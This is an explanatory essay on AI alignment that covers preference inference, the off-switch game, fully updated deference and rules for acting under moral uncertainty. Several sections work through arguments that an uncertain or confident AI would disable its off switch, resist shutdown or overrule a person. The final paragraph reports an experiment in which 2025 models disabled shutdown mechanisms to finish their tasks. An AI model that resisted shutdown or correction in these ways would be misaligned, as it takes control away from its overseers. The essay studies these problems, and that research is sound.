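*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* uses the philosophical term "thick" for concepts that both describe and evaluate, such as beauty, humour and health. Many words people use to decide whether a choice should count are also thick, including "mistake", "informed" and "autonomous".

Suppose researchers want to know whether Alice's choice of pastry was informed. They can quiz her on its ingredients and their effects, and she might get eight out of ten questions right. A longer quiz would measure her knowledge more accurately but wouldn't determine what score counts as informed. Most people would think eight was plenty for buying a pastry, and some would want a higher score on a similar quiz about surgery before she agreed to an operation.

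"Autonomous" has the same two parts. *The Specification Trap* imagines an assistant that obtains users' consent before taking any important action. Over time it builds emotional rapport with them, and they approve things they would otherwise have refused. An experiment could measure how much the rapport raises the approval rate. But friends and doctors also change what people agree to, often for the better, so the size of the effect doesn't show whether the consent was free. The paper argues that developers who wrote "respect user autonomy" before such relationships existed would not have said which meaning of consent they intended.

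Some researchers define a mistake by how people use limited mental resources. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* favours this approach, known as resource rationality, which explains many apparent errors as sensible ways of saving time and effort. Choices made after longer deliberation then count as better evidence of what a person wants. The paper suggests that this may avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result, and it would give a learner grounds to reject Alice's mirror image. But the approach also favours her Sunday plan over her choice at the counter, because she thought about the plan for longer. Researchers can measure how long she deliberated, but treating longer deliberation as more authoritative is a normative assumption, and the paper acknowledges that part of the approach's appeal is normative.

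Behavioural welfare economists have argued about the same problem. They want to judge policies by people's choices, but people choose differently depending on how and when the options are offered. In 2009, Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed to count one option as better for a person only if she never chooses the other when both are available. Alice buys the pastry at the counter but turns it down on Sunday evening, so neither having it nor going without counts as better for her. A fresh pastry still counts as better than a mouldy one, which she never picks. The result is an incomplete ranking, like those in Benavoli and colleagues' model.

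To rank more options, Bernheim and Rangel would discard choices a person made while misperceiving the options, and they hoped psychology and neuroscience could identify such choices. This would exclude Alice's choice of a pastry if she bought it because she thought it was sugar-free. It would not exclude her choice on Monday, when she bought a pastry because she was hungry, unless economists also assumed that giving in to hunger is a mistake.

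Many behavioural economists go further and try to work out what people would choose with perfect reasoning, full attention and complete self-control. Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden criticised this in 2016 as "preference purification". They argued that it pictures each person as a rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and that psychology provides no evidence that such an inner agent exists. Someone could reason perfectly and still want cake more when it is at the front of the display, so correcting errors would not show whether her stronger or weaker desire for it was the real one.

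The shell and the inner agent correspond to the planner and the reward function in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. If Infante and his co-authors are right, a perfect scan of Alice's brain might find no hidden preference between the pastry and the fruit, only her appetite, her plan and the conditions that bring out each. That would settle the question of which she really prefers by showing that it wrongly assumes she has a hidden preference. An assistant that then ordered fruit because she "really" preferred it would be following its designers' view of how she ought to choose.

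## Deferring and deciding while uncertain

An assistant that doesn't know whether Alice wants fruit for breakfast can order it anyway, do nothing, or suggest it and let her decide. Some researchers hope that an AI that is uncertain about people's preferences will choose to let them decide, and will let them switch it off for the same reason. Whether it does so depends on what it is uncertain about and whether the person knows the answer.

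### The off-switch game

In an assistance game, a person and an AI share a reward function that only the person knows. Benavoli and colleagues list three principles behind these games: the AI's only objective is to satisfy the person's preferences, it is initially uncertain what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them is the person's behaviour.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) uses this idea to study when an AI would let someone switch it off. An agent that takes its reward function for granted has a reason to disable its off switch, because it can't earn reward once it is off. The exception is when the person is perfectly rational and so would never switch it off by mistake. In the game, the AI can act, switch itself off, or defer by proposing the action and letting the person either approve it or switch the AI off.

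Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, works through an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. An assistant is considering an expensive hotel for Alice, and thinks the booking is equally likely to be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the assistant asks, there is a 60% chance that Alice likes the idea and approves, in which case the booking is worth 30 on average. Otherwise she refuses and the result is 0. Deferring is therefore worth

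0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18

The improvement of 8 over booking outright comes from the losses that her veto prevents, which average 20 and would occur 40% of the time. The same reasoning works for any action. If its value to her is U, a person who knows U turns it into the larger of U and 0, so

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The left side is strictly larger whenever the AI thinks the action could turn out either good or bad for her.

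The advantage of deferring shrinks as the assistant becomes more confident. If it thinks the booking is worth between −10 and 90, booking outright is worth 40 and deferring is worth 0.9 × 45, or 40.5. Even a slight inconvenience to Alice from being interrupted would cancel that half-point advantage. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that people who want to keep supervising an AI should not penalise it for asking.

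### When Alice does not know the answer

Suppose now that the assistant knows exactly how much Alice would enjoy the hotel. Its doubt is about how much it matters that the hotel underpays its cleaners, and Alice knows no more about that than the assistant does. The value of the booking could still be anything from −40 to 60. If she approves 60% of the time regardless of the true value, deferring is worth

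0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

This is less than the 10 from booking outright. The assistant is as uncertain as before, but here the only effect of asking is a 40% chance of losing a booking that is good on average. The case for deferring therefore depends on the person knowing something about the answer.

Alice could also know the answer imperfectly. Suppose that she gives the wrong verdict with probability ε, whether the booking is good or bad. Deferring is then worth

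0.6 × (1 − ε) × 30 + 0.4 × ε × (−20) = 18 − 26ε

The same calculation for the more confident assistant gives 40.5 − 41ε.

| How often Alice's verdict is wrong | Less confident assistant: deferring (booking outright is worth 10) | More confident assistant: deferring (booking outright is worth 40) |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 18 | 40.5 |
| 2% | 17.5 | 39.7 |
| 10% | 15.4 | 36.4 |
| 30% | 10.2 | 28.2 |

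If Alice is a moral adviser who is right 70% of the time, the less confident assistant has only a marginal reason to defer to her about the cleaners. The more confident one stops deferring once her error rate passes Neth's figure of 1.2%. He grants that this rate may be too pessimistic, but any error rate above zero has the same effect if the assistant is confident enough that booking is right. He also thinks it very plausible that an advanced AI would allow for some errors, because it might mishear Alice, and people sometimes lie about what they want or deceive themselves.

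Neth also distinguishes deferring from learning. An assistant that defers has to do what Alice says, while one that only learns can hear her answer and then ignore it. If Alice answers wrongly 2% of the time, the confident assistant still expects the booking to be worth about 2.8 after she refuses, because it thinks there is a 16% chance that she likes the hotel and said no by mistake. It would be willing to ask her, but it would book the hotel whatever she said.

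Neth accepts that an assistant with such good grounds for confidence ought to overrule her, provided its prior is reasonable. But the off-switch game appealed to designers, who can't specify people's preferences correctly, because it seemed to make an AI defer even if they got the details wrong. If deference depends on the prior, designers have to get the prior right, which may be no easier than specifying preferences. The stakes can also be much higher than in a hotel booking. In an example Neth takes from Russell, an AI has a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. If the AI is confident enough that people would accept this, it won't ask them.

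### Agents that prefer not to learn

The off-switch result also assumes that the AI values information. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never makes a decision worse in expectation if the agent maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update by Bayes' rule. Neth doubts that either condition will hold for every AI.

Some agents give extra weight to bad outcomes, as many people do, and developers might want an AI to share this caution. Suppose Alice is equally likely to gain 10 or lose 10 from a booking, and her answer is right 80% of the time. An assistant that asks and follows her answer gains 10 with probability 0.4, loses 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise gets 0. The expected value is 3, so an ordinary agent asks. A cautious agent might instead start from the worst outcome and weight each improvement by the square of the probability of doing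 at least that well:

−10 + 0.9² × 10 + 0.4² × 10 = −0.3

Doing nothing is worth 0, so this agent prefers not to ask. It would go ahead with the booking if it heard a yes, and it avoids asking because a mistaken yes could lead to a loss. Not asking is harmless here. But if the agent were already carrying out a plan, and stopping were the risky option, the same arithmetic would make it continue without consulting anyone.

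Requiring the AI to be certain that it will update correctly is also demanding. Exact Bayesian updating is computationally intractable in general, and an advanced AI would presumably know that its updating might go wrong. Neth argues that any chance of this creates some situation in which the AI should turn down free information. It is unclear how often such situations would arise in practice. Neth's argument rules out a guarantee that an AI will defer, but it doesn't show that an AI would usually refuse to.

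### What only the AI knows

In the original game, the person knows everything relevant that the AI does. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, by Garber, Subramani and colleagues, drops this assumption. In its example, a person wants to delete some files, and the AI writes code to do it. The person knows whether the computer runs an old or a new operating system, and the AI knows whether its code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely.

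| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | 5 |

If the AI always asks, the person can judge only by whether the system is old or new. Running the code is worth −1 on average on the old system and 2 on the new one, so the person approves only on the new one, and the average result is 1. If the AI instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average result rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4, or 1.75. So a perfectly rational person and an AI that shares their goal do best when the AI sometimes doesn't defer.

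Garber and colleagues show that telling the person more can make the AI defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, if the person sees only the first digit of the version number, the AI always asks. If the person sees the whole number, the best plan is for the AI to run one kind of code without asking, and the average result rises from 1 to 1.33. Letting the AI send the person a short message can also make it defer less often. But an AI that can report everything it observes loses nothing by always deferring.

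These are constructed examples, and Garber and colleagues leave open whether such cases are common. The examples assume that the AI's failure to ask also benefits the person. Not asking would be a problem if the shared reward left out something the person cares about, such as a chance to look through the files before they are gone.

### Forced choices and fixed priorities

Benavoli and colleagues prove that if a person sometimes makes mistakes, an AI that is certain of her utility function never does best by deferring to her, because it expects to lose by following her whenever she disagrees with it. They also simulated 1,000 cases in which an AI learned from 30 noisy preferences. The AI sometimes deferred when it kept track of its uncertainty about the person's utility function, but never when it kept only a single best estimate.

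The usual way of collecting preferences is therefore a problem for oversight as well as accuracy. If Alice has to choose between a croissant and a fruit salad that she can't compare, an AI that assumes she has a single utility function will infer that she makes mistakes. If it is also certain of its estimate, it will stop deferring to her. Benavoli and colleagues show that letting people say that two options are incomparable restores the original result for rational people, in that no other choice is clearly better than deferring. For people who do make mistakes, whether the AI should defer still depends on the details.

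In the same paper, Benavoli and colleagues propose that obedience to a shutdown command should not depend on uncertainty. Designers could give the AI a bonus for obeying, but any finite bonus can be too small. A bonus of 10 outweighs one unfinished task worth 3, but not four of them. An infinite bonus would make every obedient plan equally good, so the AI couldn't choose among them. Benavoli and colleagues instead use a lexicographic ordering, in which plans are compared first by whether they obey the command, and by their tasks only to break ties. This works in the model, but it means that designers put shutdown first, rather than the AI inferring that priority from what people do.

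### Fully updated deference

An AI that defers because it is uncertain may stop deferring once it has learned enough. Yudkowsky calls this the problem of fully updated deference. Suppose a powerful AI assigns equal probability to three accounts of what people value. Pursuing the right one would be worth 10 to people, and pursuing a wrong one would be worth 0. People know what they value but are less capable than the AI, so acting on their own they would achieve a result worth 6.

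| What the AI does | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Pursues one account now | 3.3 |
| Lets people switch it off | 6 |
| Stays on, learns from people which account is right, then pursues it | Nearly 10 |

If the AI had only the first two options, it would accept being switched off. The third option is better than either, so the AI has a reason to keep running until it has learned what it needs. After that, it has no reason to defer. Yudkowsky adds that an AI that can foresee this has a reason to resist shutdown from the start. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves acknowledged a version of the problem, in which an AI with other sources of information may prefer to disable its off switch, learn, and then decide.

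Ivan Vendrov, an AI researcher, objects that this is no failure if the AI is right. If one of the three accounts is correct, people get nearly 10 instead of 6 when the AI stays on. If none is correct, the designers gave the AI a bad prior, a separate problem that any advocate of this approach already has to solve. On this view, fully updated deference is not a further argument against making AIs uncertain about people's preferences.

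In his reply, Christiano agrees that the approach works if designers can write down a procedure that reaches the right answer with unlimited data. But many researchers doubt that designers can do this, for the reasons behind his "easy goal inference problem", and want an AI that accepts correction so that designers don't have to. People would most need the off switch if none of the three accounts were right. Suppose this is the case, and that people would get 1 if the AI pursued the account that best fits their behaviour. The AI still calculates that staying on is worth nearly 10, so it resists shutdown, and people get 1 instead of 6.

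Vendrov and Christiano agree on most of the logic and differ largely in what they expect uncertainty to achieve. Uncertainty doesn't protect people from a prior that excludes the truth, or from a misspecified model of humans that leads the AI to a confident mistake, but it may still help for a while. Russell, as Christiano understands him, hopes that cognitive science can keep pace with AI, so that the current best estimate of human values is always good enough to act on. Christiano finds this mostly plausible for a short period, and Vendrov thinks the time gained could be very valuable.

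### Uncertainty that evidence cannot remove

A designer might try to prevent full updating by giving the AI a doubt that it can never resolve. Yudkowsky argues that this fails. On his account, the AI gains something by following people's choices only if it believes that they reflect the right answer, and if they do, it can learn the answer by watching them.

If nothing people do is evidence about the question, the AI has no reason to consult them about it. If the assistant is unsure how much the cleaners' pay matters and thinks Alice can't help, it books the hotel because 10 is more than 6, and it will do the same next year. Like the agent that never learns how the coin in the sealed box landed, it acts on a fixed average, so it makes the same choices as an AI that is certain the average is correct. Permanent uncertainty of this kind makes an AI hedge between possible values without making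 it defer to anyone.

Deference can last if Alice keeps having something new to contribute. Her tastes and circumstances change, so an assistant that knew everything about her last spring may still need to ask her today. She may also have no breakfast budget until she sets one, in which case the assistant can't work it out in advance. But when her decision settles the matter, the assistant may have a reason to influence what she says.

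The assistant may also value her having the final say. If it gives this a value of 5, deferring about the hotel is worth 6 + 5 = 11, more than the 10 from booking outright, so it defers even if her judgement is no better than a guess. Many people would want an assistant to respect their choices like this. But the 5 is a normative weight that a designer has chosen, or that the assistant has learned from people who think such choices matter. Designers could also train deference directly. *The Veto Variable* describes Christiano's proposal that rewarding an AI for deferring and penalising it for avoiding shutdown could make its willingness to accept correction stable, without deriving that willingness from uncertainty.

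### Whether moral uncertainty should affect decisions

Even an assistant that always defers to Alice has to choose her breakfast when she says, "You decide." If it is still unsure whether her health matters regardless of what she wants, it needs a way to choose despite that doubt. Philosophers disagree about whether such doubts should affect a decision at all.

Suppose someone gives a friend with a headache what they reasonably believe are painkillers, but the pills are rat poison. In *Does MITE Make Right?*, Hedden distinguishes two senses of "ought". This person objectively ought to keep the pills away from the friend, but given their beliefs about the facts, they ought to hand the pills over. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord think there is also something people ought to do given their moral uncertainty, which Hedden tentatively denies.

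He gives three reasons. People can't always discover what is in a bottle, but they could in principle discover basic moral truths if those are knowable by reflection alone. Like the Excluders Robinson discusses, he doubts that moral ignorance excuses people the way factual ignorance does. And he thinks a person who hedges between moral theories has flawed motives, because good people care about their friends' welfare and about honesty, not about minimising their expected wrongness.

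MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord describe a diner who would enjoy a vegetarian risotto and foie gras equally. She is sure that the risotto is morally fine but thinks that the foie gras might be seriously wrong. It seems that she ought to order the risotto even if foie gras is harmless. Hedden can explain what is wrong with someone who chooses an option they are certain is worse, because that person is acting against their own moral beliefs. The diner has only a doubt about foie gras, so his explanation doesn't obviously cover her.

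Hedden's reasons also have less force for someone designing an assistant than for someone judging a person. A designer doesn't need to settle whether the assistant would deserve blame or whether its motives are admirable. Telling the assistant to act on the true moral theory doesn't help if nobody knows which theory that is. Moral doubts can also affect the assistant's factual estimates even if its designer excludes those doubts from its decisions, as Robinson's case of the messenger looking for Zoe shows.

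### Three rules, three breakfasts

The rule that Hedden criticises is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. Each moral theory t gives each option a a number, its choiceworthiness t(a). The assistant multiplies each number by its credence in the theory, c(t), which is the probability it gives to that theory being right, and adds up the results:

EC(a) = Σ c(t) × t(a)

Suppose the assistant has a credence of 0.6 in the view that only Alice's wants matter, and 0.4 in the view that only her health does. It can order a pastry, fruit, or a small pastry with some fruit.

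| Option | Wants view | Health view | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pastry | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Small pastry with fruit | 8 | 50 | 24.8 |
| Fruit | 0 | 100 | 40 |

Under the rule, the assistant orders fruit. If it instead followed the view it finds more probable, it would order the pastry, however much was at stake on the other view.

The weakness of expected choiceworthiness is that the result depends on the scale of each theory's numbers. Multiplying all of a theory's numbers by 10 doesn't change how it ranks options, or even gambles between them. But if we divide only the health view's numbers by 10, the mixed breakfast wins, and if we divide them by 100, the pastry does. Nothing in the two views shows which scale is right.

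In a larger example from Hedden, a policy would raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion and halve average happiness. One theory ranks outcomes by total happiness and another by average happiness. If we use the total and the average as the numbers for the two theories, the rule favours the policy unless the decision-maker is more than 99.99999999% confident that the average is what matters. Multiplying the average by a large constant helps here, but any choice of constant is arbitrary. Some theories don't fit the framework. If a theory forbids even the smallest risk of murder, no finite number can represent that prohibition, and an infinite number would make the theory override all others, however improbable the theory is.

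MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord propose variance voting for theories that share no common scale. The method rescales each theory's numbers to have the same variance, which gives theories with equal credence equal influence. For Alice, this means subtracting each view's mean from its numbers and dividing by its standard deviation, which is 4.3 for the wants view and 40.8 for the health view.

| Option | Wants view, rescaled | Health view, rescaled | Weighted total |
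|---|---|---|---|
| Pastry | 0.93 | −1.22 | 0.07 |
| Small pastry with fruit | 0.46 | 0 | 0.28 |
| Fruit | −1.39 | 1.22 | −0.34 |

The mixed breakfast now wins, and it would still win if we multiplied either view's original numbers by a constant. But the result of variance voting can depend on which other options are listed. Suppose the bakery also sells a box of twelve doughnuts, which is worth 0 on the wants view and −500 on the health view. Neither view favours the box, but it increases the health view's variance so much that, after rescaling, the other breakfasts score almost the same on that view, and the assistant orders the pastry. A designer could avoid this by calculating the variance over a fixed list of options, but would then have to decide what belongs on the list.

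In Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord's parliamentary model, each theory sends delegates to a parliament in proportion to its credence. The delegates bargain and then vote. If the majority always won, the 60 delegates for Alice's wants could ignore the 40 for her health. The delegates therefore bargain as if each option's chance of winning equaled its share of the votes. Without a deal, the wants delegates would expect 0.6 × 10 = 6 and the health delegates 0.4 × 100 = 40. The mixed breakfast gives them 8 and 50, so both groups accept it. The model needs no common scale, but its result can depend on the bargaining rules, particularly when several compromises would suit everyone.

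### Machines that use these rules

In 2020, Ecoffet and Lehman tested some of these ideas on reinforcement learning agents in small simulated versions of the trolley problem. The agents divided their credence between utilitarianism and a theory that forbids causing harm. In one design, each theory had a limited number of votes in proportion to its credence, and the system learned to cast them for the outcomes that theory favored. These agents were insensitive to how many lives were at stake and failed to find compromises. Agents that used variance voting did better on both counts. The experiments showed that a learning system can use such rules, but the researchers supplied the theories, the numbers and the credences.

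Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, question whether credences should stay fixed. They imagine a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital, in a country under blockade. The robot can save either an unconscious patient or a stock of insulin that many people may need. Utilitarianism favours the insulin if the blockade lasts, but the robot has too little time and computing power to predict reliably whether it will. Szabo and Modgil would therefore reduce the weight of utilitarianism when the robot evaluates saving the insulin, but leave it unchanged for saving the patient.

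Using different weights for different actions has an odd consequence, which Szabo and Modgil acknowledge. An action can lose even though every theory prefers it. Suppose that utilitarianism gives the insulin 10 and the patient 9, and a rule-based theory gives them 2 and 1. If utilitarianism has a weight of 0.1 for the insulin and 0.5 for the patient, the totals are

insulin: 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8

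patient: 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 1 = 5

Szabo and Modgil compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds in every group reverses when the groups are combined, and take it to show the limits of aggregation that ignores context. Another diagnosis is that the robot wrongly treats a descriptive uncertainty, how long the blockade will last, as evidence against utilitarianism. A utilitarian would already value the insulin less because of that uncertainty, so the robot shouldn't also lower its credence in the theory.

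Other recent proposals change the rule itself. *Expected Moral Shortfall for Ethical Competence in Decision-making Models* (2026) borrows a risk measure from finance, the average severity of the worst outcomes. *MET* (2026) asks a language model to select the approaches that suit a situation from a list that includes reasoning within a single theory, following the most probable answer, maximising expected value and avoiding the most harmful outcome. In Alice's case, some of these approaches lead to different breakfasts, so a model that selects the approach has made much of the moral decision before it weighs the options.

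### What developers tell their models

Companies that deploy language models give them written guidance on such questions, not a formula. The AI company Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. In it, Anthropic asks them to treat moral questions as open, much like unresolved scientific ones, and to spread their confidence over different views instead of adopting one framework, but to keep strongly to conventional behaviour in practice. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec rely more on a ranking of whose instructions take precedence. They tell models to describe the main positions on contested moral questions fairly, but to say plainly that practices such as slavery are wrong. When a request is unclear, models should weigh the harm of a wrong guess against the inconvenience of asking, as the assistant does in the hotel example.

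The two documents differ mainly in how much they rely on the model's moral judgement. Anthropic's relies on it more, but also gives very high priority to not undermining human oversight, and makes that priority independent of the model's uncertainty about its own judgement. Under this guidance, greater confidence would not be a reason for Claude to stop accepting correction. In this respect the guidance is closer to the lexicographic ordering of Benavoli and colleagues than to the off-switch game.

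Stating a priority doesn't ensure that a model follows it. Benavoli and colleagues cite an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which models working through several tasks learned that they would be shut down before finishing. Several leading models of 2025, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes disabled the shutdown mechanism to continue. When the researchers moved the instruction to allow shutdown into the system prompt, which developers intend to take precedence over other instructions, most of the models became more likely to resist.
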